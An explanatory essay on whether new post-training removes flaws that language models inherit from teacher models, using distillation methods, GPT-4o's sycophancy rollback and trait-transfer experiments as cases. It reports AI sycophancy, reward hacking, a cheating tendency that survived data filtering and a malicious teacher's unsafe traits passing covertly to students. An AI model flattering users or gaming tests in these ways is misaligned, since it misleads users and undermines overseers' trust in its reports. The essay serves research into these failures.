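# Whether fresh post-training removes flaws inherited from teacher models

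## How is a new model built from an older one?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set through training. Much of the training material is human writing, but developers also use earlier models to write example answers, to grade a new model's attempts, and sometimes to provide the weights from which training starts. Researchers call the older model the teacher and the newer one the student.

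Some teacher models flatter their users (sycophancy) or state falsehoods as fact (hallucination). Others pass programming tests with shortcuts that defeat the tests' purpose (reward hacking). A student model may pick up such faults from its teacher before its developer trains it further with new data and new scoring. The question is whether that later training removes them.

Whether new training removes inherited flaws affects how far anyone can rely on one model to catch another's mistakes. Suppose two models each miss one software bug in ten. If they fail independently, both will miss a given bug about one time in a hundred. If one inherited its blind spot from the other, both may miss the same one in ten, in which case the second check adds nothing. Likewise, replacing a faulty model with its successor may not help if the successor inherited the fault. If new training erases old flaws,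 successive and related models fail more independently.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, the corpus was 14.8 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage of text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also describes a stage between the two, called mid-training, which adds specialised knowledge, such as knowledge of medicine or a firm's internal documents.

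OpenAI described its post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), published after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had made it flatter users. OpenAI starts with a base model and uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it to reproduce ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". The training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an example response more probable in its position. When an older model writes these responses, it can pass on its faults, because errors in fine-tuning data can carry over into the new model's behaviour, as the DeepSeek-AI team warn in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

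The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses to a prompt, the developer's system rates them, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the result, and OpenAI acknowledges that each "has its quirks". User feedback, for example, can favour agreeable answers.

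The DeepSeek-AI team give the arithmetic for their own method. For each question the model writes a group of answers, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the update depends on how that reward compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right (reward 1) and the other three are wrong (reward 0), the right one gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The formula also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the DeepSeek-AI team periodically replace with the latest version of the model.

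The method compares the model's answers only with one another, so it does not target an inherited flaw that appears in all four answers or affects no reward signal. Such a flaw may still fade as a side effect of other changes.

### What "fresh" post-training can mean

Developers and journalists use the word "new" for at least three different jobs, and they leave different amounts of the old model in place.

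A developer may run new post-training on the same base model. OpenAI did this for each of the five major updates it made to GPT-4o in the model's first year, mostly to change its personality and helpfulness. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately and then merged them into a single model. All five updates still built on what the base model had learned in pretraining.

A developer may instead build a new base and post-train that, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that it was the first model since GPT-4.5 with a completely retrained base, which implies that the numbered releases in between did not start from scratch. GPT-6 Astra is a later and better-documented case. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", but it also lists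 GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, so older models can still influence one with a new base. A new base also makes improvements harder to attribute. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the changes between them ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL, and any of these could have removed a given flaw.

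The remaining option is to continue training a finished model. Thinking Machines Lab took Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had already gone through post-training for reasoning and following instructions, and trained it further on the lab's own company documents. As the model learned the new material, it lost some of its old behaviour. The lab cites earlier research in which RL changed only small parts of a network, which could make its effects fragile under heavy further training. To slow the loss, the lab mixed in chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written, and these preserved the model's chat skills better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did. The lab deliberately used the old model's outputs to preserve good habits, but the same procedure could preserve bad ones too.

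### Four routes from the old model to the new

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a useful example because older models influenced it in all the main ways.

The most direct way to build a new model from an older one is to start with the older model's weights. A firm that downloads an open chatbot and trains it further on the firm's insurance policies starts with all of that chatbot's habits. DeepSeek built R1 from the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had also used to make its ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3. R1 and V3 therefore share their pretraining, although R1 did not start from V3's finished weights.

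An older model's answers can also serve as fine-tuning data. A shop might ask a large model to draft ten thousand replies to customer emails and train a small model on them. Building R1 took more steps. DeepSeek first used RL to train R1-Zero to reason, without fine-tuning it on examples. R1-Zero then wrote solutions to thousands of problems, the team kept the readable ones with correct final answers, and V3 tidied their wording and format. The main fine-tuning set came later and held about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and for these the team reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data.

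They filtered wrong answers, mixed languages and overlong paragraphs out of this material. This kind of filter removes the faults it tests for but lets others through if the answer is right.

OpenAI has described a similar practice. At the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, a researcher said the company had used its earlier model o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" for GPT-5, and that each generation would increasingly help generate training for the next (transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*).

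A teacher model can shape a student by judging answers, even if it writes none of the student's training text. Typically, an older model picks the better of two draft replies to a customer, and the developer trains the new model to favor replies like the ones picked. For R1, V3 judged whether some answers matched a reference solution when a simple rule could not. One of the team's prompts tells a judging model to write its own answer first and then compare two candidates with it, so an error in the judge's answer can lead it to reject a correct candidate. An even older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test cases for coding problems, but the team screened the results against solutions they knew to be right or wrong.

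The last route can occur without anyone intending it. Someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum, and a crawler later collects the page for another company's pretraining corpus. The DeepSeek-AI team did not deliberately put synthetic data into V3-Base, but they found that some web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and they accept that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. They also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Both statements can be true. Text *about* a model may also matter, and Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* lists this among the ways current behaviour could persist in later systems.

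Developers disclose little about which models they use to teach new ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three of its own models and mentions other internal and third-party models without naming them, but it doesn't say how much it used any of them.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. Its several forms differ in what information the student receives.

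The simplest method is to have the older model, the teacher, write answers and train the new model, the student, to reproduce them, as in supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't require access to the teacher's internals, so a company can use a rival's model as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the student reached 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The lab also cites research in which students trained this way picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

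Distillation on output probabilities conveys more per token. At every position a model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the student trains to match the whole list. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this form to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015 and write the quantity to minimise as

$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

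where $c$ is the text so far, $q$ the teacher's probability for token $a$, and $\pi$ the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Imagine a teacher that completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 8%. A single sampled answer would probably show the student only Canberra. The probabilities show it the error too, in the right proportion, and the formula rewards copying it. Over a great many samples the two methods pursue the same target, since Sydney would turn up in about eight answers out of a hundred.

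Both forms train the student on text it didn't write. In use, the student continues from its own text, so one early mistake can lead it into situations the teacher's examples never covered. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning, in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step can produce a total error that grows as $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error.

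On-policy distillation is a response to this. The student writes and the teacher scores. For each token $y_t$ that the student has produced, training computes

$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

and makes the token more likely if $r_t$ is positive, less likely if it is negative. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05 scores about −2.3. Thinking Machines Lab likens the process to a chess coach who grades every move, where ordinary RL reports only whether the player won. In one of its examples a small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The larger teacher marked down the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It left the wrong final answer almost unpenalised, because that answer followed predictably from what came before.

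Training with such detailed feedback takes relatively little compute. In the Qwen developers' figures, which the lab reproduces, RL raised a student's score on the same mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800 hours. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe the method as increasingly common in post-training, citing Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

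The score measures agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a student model trained on the teacher's scores alone, with no reward for completing tasks. The student picked up the teacher's habit of shorter reasoning and maintained its performance. That habit is fairly harmless, but the same scoring would also reward the student for copying an unwelcome one.

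This kind of scoring acts on tokens the student has produced, so it does little to directly encourage a phrase the student would almost never write, however likely the teacher would be to write it. Developers therefore often fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first, so that it can produce new phrases, and then have the teacher score the student's own attempts. The scoring step typically runs on the same software as reinforcement learning, and developers can combine it with ordinary task rewards. This means a model that has been through "new RL" may have been scored by an older model throughout.

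## How can an inherited flaw be told apart from one made by a shared recipe?

Suppose a developer finds that its new model flatters users about as much as the old one did, despite fresh reinforcement learning. The new model may have learned the habit from example answers that the old model wrote. But the developer also reused the same reward signals, including users' thumbs-up ratings, and those could have taught the new model to flatter even if it had never trained on the old model's output.

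An inherited flaw is one that the student would not have, or would have less of, if its teacher had lacked it. To test for inheritance, a developer swaps in a teacher without the flaw and keeps everything else the same. A shared recipe is the set of training methods, reward signals, tasks and graders that a developer carries over from one model to the next. To test whether the recipe causes the flaw, the developer keeps the teacher and replaces the reward signals and tasks. If either change lowers the flaw rate, whatever the developer replaced was a cause of the flaw.

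The flaw may also come from pretraining, before the teacher or the recipe had any effect. Web text contains plenty of flattery and confidently stated errors, and a model may learn both from it. Such a flaw could remain after both the teacher and the recipe are replaced, and change only with a new base model.

A single flaw can have all three causes, but each calls for a different remedy. A developer can filter or replace a bad teacher's answers, but this helps little if the reward signals produce the same flaw again. If pretraining is responsible, the developer needs a different corpus or training that targets the flaw directly.

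An older model that grades the new model's answers is hard to classify. It is a teacher because it supplies scores, but also part of the recipe because the developer reuses it. An experimenter can avoid this problem by swapping the grader separately from the model that writes the examples.

### Measuring what a student retains

Comparing a student's flaw rate directly with its teacher's overstates inheritance, since the student might have shown some of the flaw anyway. The retention ratio allows for this:

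$$R = \frac{s - c}{t - c}$$

Here $t$ is the teacher's flaw rate, $s$ is the student's, and $c$ is the rate in a comparison student trained the same way but from a clean teacher. The numerator is the extra flaw rate that the student got from its teacher, and the denominator is the extra flaw rate that it could have inherited. A ratio of 0 means the student retained none of the teacher's extra flaw, and 1 means it retained all of it.

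Suppose a teacher flatters users in 50% of test conversations, its student does so in 40%, and the comparison student does so in 30%. The ratio is then (40 − 30)/(50 − 30), or one half. Without the comparison student, the student would seem to have kept four-fifths of the habit. If the comparison student also flatters users in 40% of conversations, the ratio is zero and the flawed teacher made no difference.

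Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the numerator of this ratio in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They gave one teacher a trait, such as a liking for tigers, and left a matched teacher without it. Both teachers wrote material unrelated to the trait. The team removed any explicit mention of the trait, then trained one student on each teacher's material in the same way. Subtracting one student's score from the other's removes the effect of the training format and recipe alone. In a test with a malicious teacher, the student gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of prompts after training on 10,000 examples and to 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. The amount a student inherits therefore depends on how much of the teacher's output it sees, and a small pilot study could underestimate it.

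The ratio becomes unreliable when the teacher is barely worse than the comparison student. If $t$ is 32% and $c$ is 30%, a student that scores 31% has a ratio of 0.5 and one that scores 33% has a ratio of 1.5, but that two-point gap in scores could easily be chance. The ratio also misses a flaw that changes form between teacher and student. Dong and colleagues found that, with small amounts of data, a teacher that favoured tigers could produce a student that favoured lions.

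### Changing the teacher and the recipe separately

To compare the teacher's influence with the recipe's, a developer needs four students, one for each combination. The flaw rates below are invented.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed teacher | 40% | 12% |
| Clean teacher | 30% | 5% |

Switching to the new recipe lowers the rate by 28 points with the flawed teacher and by 25 with the clean one. Switching to the clean teacher lowers it by 10 points under the old recipe and by 7 under the new. The recipe has the larger effect, so a developer who can make only one change would do better to change the recipe.

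The teacher still matters. The flawed teacher raises the rate by a third under the old recipe, from 30% to 40%, and more than doubles it under the new one, from 5% to 12%. Once the developer has changed the recipe, inheritance accounts for most of the remaining flaw.

The retention ratio can exaggerate how much inheritance the new recipe removes. If the flawed teacher's rate is 50%, the ratio falls from 0.5 under the old recipe to (12 − 5)/(50 − 5), or about 0.16, under the new one, although the teacher's contribution falls only from 10 points to 7. Most of the drop in the ratio comes from the denominator, which grows from 20 to 45 because the comparison student improved so much. It is safer to report the difference in points alongside the ratio.

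The last 5% could come from pretraining, from defects that remain in the new recipe, or from mistakes in the test. Repeating the experiment on a second base model would help separate these causes, but it would require training four more students.

Developers tend to change several things at once. A developer who switches from the flawed teacher and old recipe to the clean teacher and new recipe sees the rate fall from 40% to 5%, but cannot tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI also made two changes when its GPT-5 models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. It removed a reward signal that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of the training data. Doing both is a sensible way to remove a flaw, but it makes the cause harder to establish.

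### Why a recurring flaw proves so little

When a flaw returns in a new model, it is tempting to conclude that the old model passed it on. But a reused recipe would also bring it back. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how little the observation helps. Treating the two explanations as rivals for simplicity,

$$\frac{P(\text{inherited} \mid \text{recurs})}{P(\text{recipe} \mid \text{recurs})} = \frac{P(\text{recurs} \mid \text{inherited})}{P(\text{recurs} \mid \text{recipe})} \times \frac{P(\text{inherited})}{P(\text{recipe})}$$

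Suppose a flaw has a 90% chance of recurring if it was inherited and an 80% chance if the recipe causes it. Seeing it recur should move someone who began undecided from 50% to only about 53% in favour of inheritance. The flaw's disappearance is just as ambiguous if the developer changed the teacher, the rewards and the base model together.

The kind of flaw is a weak clue to its origin. A strange habit that no sensible reward would favour seems more likely to be inherited than a general tendency to please. But OpenAI traced one such habit, the goblins, partly to a reward.

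When models from two different companies share a flaw, they seem to have no teacher in common, so the flaw might appear to come from a common recipe, such as training on human ratings. Models from different companies do make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and more often when they share a provider or an architecture. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even after controlling for those factors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

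*The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists similar training on human feedback, overlapping web text and similar architectures as possible reasons, but its data cannot separate their effects.

The companies may not have separate teachers either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude models and improve their own. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, according to a New York Times account relayed by TechRound. Chatbot answers also reach other companies' pretraining data through the web, as they did with DeepSeek-V3. A flaw that two companies share could therefore be inherited.

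Some of the resemblance may also come from how researchers measure it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to open-ended prompts. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models. A reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), points out that answers to the same prompt tend to look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the reply leaves open whether there is a real effect. The same caution applies to flaws, since asking two models the same leading question may cause both to invent similar references.

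### Does behaviour carry over by default?

Forethought argues that student models do inherit flaws from their teachers, mainly through synthetic data. Developers select much of this data for its correct answers, as DeepSeek did for R1, but Forethought cites an experiment suggesting that flaws can survive such selection. Researchers prompted a model to look for ways to cheat on tasks, then kept only the attempts in which it did not cheat. A student trained on those attempts, without the prompt, still picked up a tendency to cheat, plausibly because the reasoning discussed cheating.

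Forethought also appeals to the persona selection model. On this theory, training a language model to give a certain reply also teaches it to be the kind of character that would give that reply. A student trained on an older model's answers would then resemble the older model in ways that can't be seen in any single answer.

The cheating experiment is good evidence that a trait can get past a filter, but not that it would survive a later round of reinforcement learning that penalised cheating. Forethought expects developers to be able to train away behaviours that are narrow and easy to notice, because they can write training data against them. It is more worried about abstract attitudes and goals. If it is right, a verbal tic should be fairly easy to remove, but a general readiness to please should be much harder.

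Forethought describes other kinds of inertia that don't involve inheritance. A company may have built its training pipeline around a particular set of behavioural rules, and may hesitate to change rules that have held up over billions of conversations. This is a reason to expect shared recipes to persist, so a model can resemble its predecessor without having learned anything from it.

Developers' own accounts of flaws tend to suggest a different view, that the rewards in each round of training determine the outcome. OpenAI looked for the cause of GPT-4o's flattery among the changes in the faulty update, and its account stresses how reward signals were weighted. It did not consider whether the older models that wrote example answers had the same tendency. If rewards determine the outcome, what a student inherits from its teacher is only a starting point, and a developer with better rewards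 need not worry much about it.

Engineers who want to know why an update went wrong naturally compare it with the previous version. This biases the investigation, because if both versions had the same teacher, the comparison won't show the teacher's influence, however large it is. The engineers can correctly identify what made the flaw worse and still miss why the model had it at all.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always determines a model's final behavior. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the finished models. Both sets scored similarly on a range of safety tests, including one for cheating on programming problems. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and accept that future versions may differ.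 The result alone also doesn't show that the traits came from the teacher, because fine-tuning data includes prompts as well as answers, and the prompts could be the source. When Google DeepMind kept the prompts and swapped the teacher, two of three unwanted traits largely depended on which teacher was used, and the third did not.

Both views predict that successive models will share flaws, so a list of shared flaws cannot settle the disagreement. The views do lead to different priorities. Someone who believes that rewards determine which flaws appear will work on better graders and user signals. Someone persuaded by Forethought will also check what older models wrote, and will follow its recommendation to build fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning tasks and tests for an alternative behaviour before anyone needs it.

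### Flaws that pretraining has already set

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a two-by-two experiment to find out where models' cognitive biases come from. A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement of the kind psychologists study in people. To measure anchoring, for instance, they asked a model what share of some testing equipment it would allocate to a new procedure, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. A higher second answer gives a positive score, on a scale from −1 to 1. They measured 32 biases in this general way.

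They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of example answers that developers had originally used to fine-tune them. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, and T5's set, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks. The team fine-tuned each base model on each set three times, with a different random seed each time. Models should share similar biases with others built on the same base if pretraining caused the biases, or with others trained on the same set if the fine-tuning data did.

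To measure resemblance, the team treated each model's 32 scores as its position in space and calculated how well different groupings fitted. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance $a$ from the others in its group with its average distance $b$ from the other group:

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average score over all models is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Only the grouping by base model did significantly better than shuffled labels. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned.

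So pretraining mattered more, although 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlapped a good deal. The framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality", fits this result well. OLMo averaged 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after Flan, while T5 averaged 0.13 and 0.11. The endowment effect, a tendency to overvalue what one owns, fits less well. OLMo scored −0.55 after Tulu-2 and −0.15 after Flan, so the fine-tuning data made a difference.

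A base model can influence a flaw that appears only after fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the two base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Finding no flaw in a base model therefore doesn't rule out pretraining as a cause.

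Chance had a large effect on some scores. Three OLMo models trained on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. A researcher who trained only one model per combination could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the teacher or the recipe.

The experiment has limits as a guide to commercial models. None of the models the team trained went through reinforcement learning, and the team used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the effect may not come from their pretraining text alone. The fine-tuning data was ordinary instruction data, not designed to remove biases, so the result doesn't show that training aimed at a particular bias would fail. It does suggest that routine fine-tuning leaves much of a base model's pattern in place,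 which matters for a model like GPT-4o, whose updates all used the same base.

### Who can run these tests

Itzhak and colleagues could run their experiment because the base models and the fine-tuning data were public. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, also relies on open models. Its main tests use two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one OLMo-2 model, each with four saved versions: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimisation (training on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely), and the final release. Comparing these versions shows at which stage a flaw grows. Researchers would still need to swap the teacher to know whether a rise during fine-tuning came from the teacher's answers or from the choice of prompts.

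Companies that sell access to closed models rarely offer the base version, so outsiders cannot even compare a model before and after post-training. They have to rely on what the developer publishes about its training and on how the finished models behave.

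## Was GPT-4o's sycophancy inherited or newly rewarded?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update and went back to an earlier version of the same model, which allows a rough comparison between two rounds of post-training.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and late on Sunday they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

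### What the update changed

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

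An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone altering the primary signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it carries 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and reinforcement learning starts to favour flattery. The two answers tie when user approval carries a third of the weight. Starting from the 90% weighting, three changes that each moved ten points of weight to approval would together reverse the result, but the honest answer would still score higher after any one or two of them.

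OpenAI's two accounts differ on how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first statement, treats such feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI trains models and blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account, published a few days later, calls the ratings an "additional" signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way. But if the earlier version had also learned from them, some of its milder sycophancy may have had the same cause.

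### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

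OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please users would do well whether or not its answers had improved. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

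### The rollback as a natural experiment

The version OpenAI restored was less sycophantic than the one it withdrew. Both used the same base model, as did all GPT-4o updates, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. Something in the new post-training must have caused most of the increase, or at least triggered it.

The comparison cannot show which change made GPT-4o more sycophantic, because OpenAI made several at once and has not published results for versions with only one of them. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It also did not say what the "fresher data" was or who wrote it. If that data included example answers from a more flattering model, GPT-4o could have learned some of its added sycophancy from them, with the change in rewards also contributing.

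Memory complicates the question further because it can make a model more agreeable without any change to its weights. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 models by inserting a profile of the user just before a question. The rate at which the models agreed when the situation called for correction or challenge rose by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

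The earlier version also had the flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. The rollback doesn't show whether further training could have removed the behaviour, because OpenAI restored the old weights instead of correcting the new ones.

### Ratings that reward agreement

The usual explanation for the older tendency is human preference data, which consists of answers that people have compared and ranked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and became a standard reference for the idea that human ratings encourage it. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, training a model on their choices rewards agreement, regardless of which teacher model it had.

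Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined this explanation using three public collections of ratings. An AI grader placed each answer on a scale from 0, for strongly challenging the user, to 6, for explicitly endorsing what the user said. The team then calculated

$$\text{margin} = P(\text{preferred answer more agreeable}) - P(\text{preferred answer less agreeable})$$

In HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

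Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. When they made valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Invalid claims about morals or relationships are a better test, and for these the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore depends heavily on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Of the three, Chatbot Arena most resembles ChatGPT's thumbs data, since real users vote on answers to their own prompts. Rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right may still do some harm if it learns to agree with users in general.

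However, people don't seem to want unlimited flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions, some with help from an ordinary chatbot and some with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. The ordinary one already favoured whatever the participant was inclined to do, so it may have been about as agreeable as people like. This fits poorly with the idea that user feedback always pushes models towards more flattery, though OpenAI's A/B testers did like the April update.

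Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an experiment close to a controlled version of what happened to GPT-4o. They trained copies of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning with an AI judge. For some copies, the scoring rules emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. For others, matching rules suppressed the same values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher in the copies whose rules emphasised the values. All the copies began with identical weights, so inheritance cannot account for the gap. The effect was modest, and the team had searched for values likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

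### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations typical of ChatGPT and used the score as a reward signal. The company had concluded that changing the system prompt, its quick fix in April, had less effect than changing post-training.

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These comparisons used the latest GPT-4o, which OpenAI was running months after the rollback. GPT-4o therefore remained quite sycophantic through repeated rounds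 of new post-training, and the large drop came with GPT-5, which OpenAI had specifically trained to avoid sycophancy.

OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to report its improvement. If the same kind of grader produced both sets of scores, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that grader detects while keeping subtler forms. The results from real traffic reduce this concern because those conversations were not a fixed test set, but they still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

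If GPT-4o was GPT-5's teacher, which OpenAI has not said, the figures put a rough upper limit on inheritance. The retention ratio requires a comparison student that nobody outside OpenAI has, but the ratio is highest if that student would have scored zero. It would then be 0.052/0.145, so on this measure the fast version of GPT-5 could have inherited at most about 36% of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The true share could be far lower, since some of the 0.052 may come from pretraining or from rewards that still favour agreement.

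User feedback continued to influence the model's manner after release. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. The changes included small touches such as "Good question", and OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. The developer who started the thread complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers.

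### Later OpenAI models

The 2025 figures are hard to track through OpenAI's later publications. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI included tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, in its standard safety checks. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can discourage attachment and still praise a bad business plan.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 update, has no section on sycophancy. In its simulated conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.987, the first GPT-5.5 Instant 0.965, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant 0.989, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.961 (higher is better). OpenAI considered the last two largely comparable, so the scores show no clear trend. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company's announcement of the update, promises "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful"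 but gives no measurement of this.

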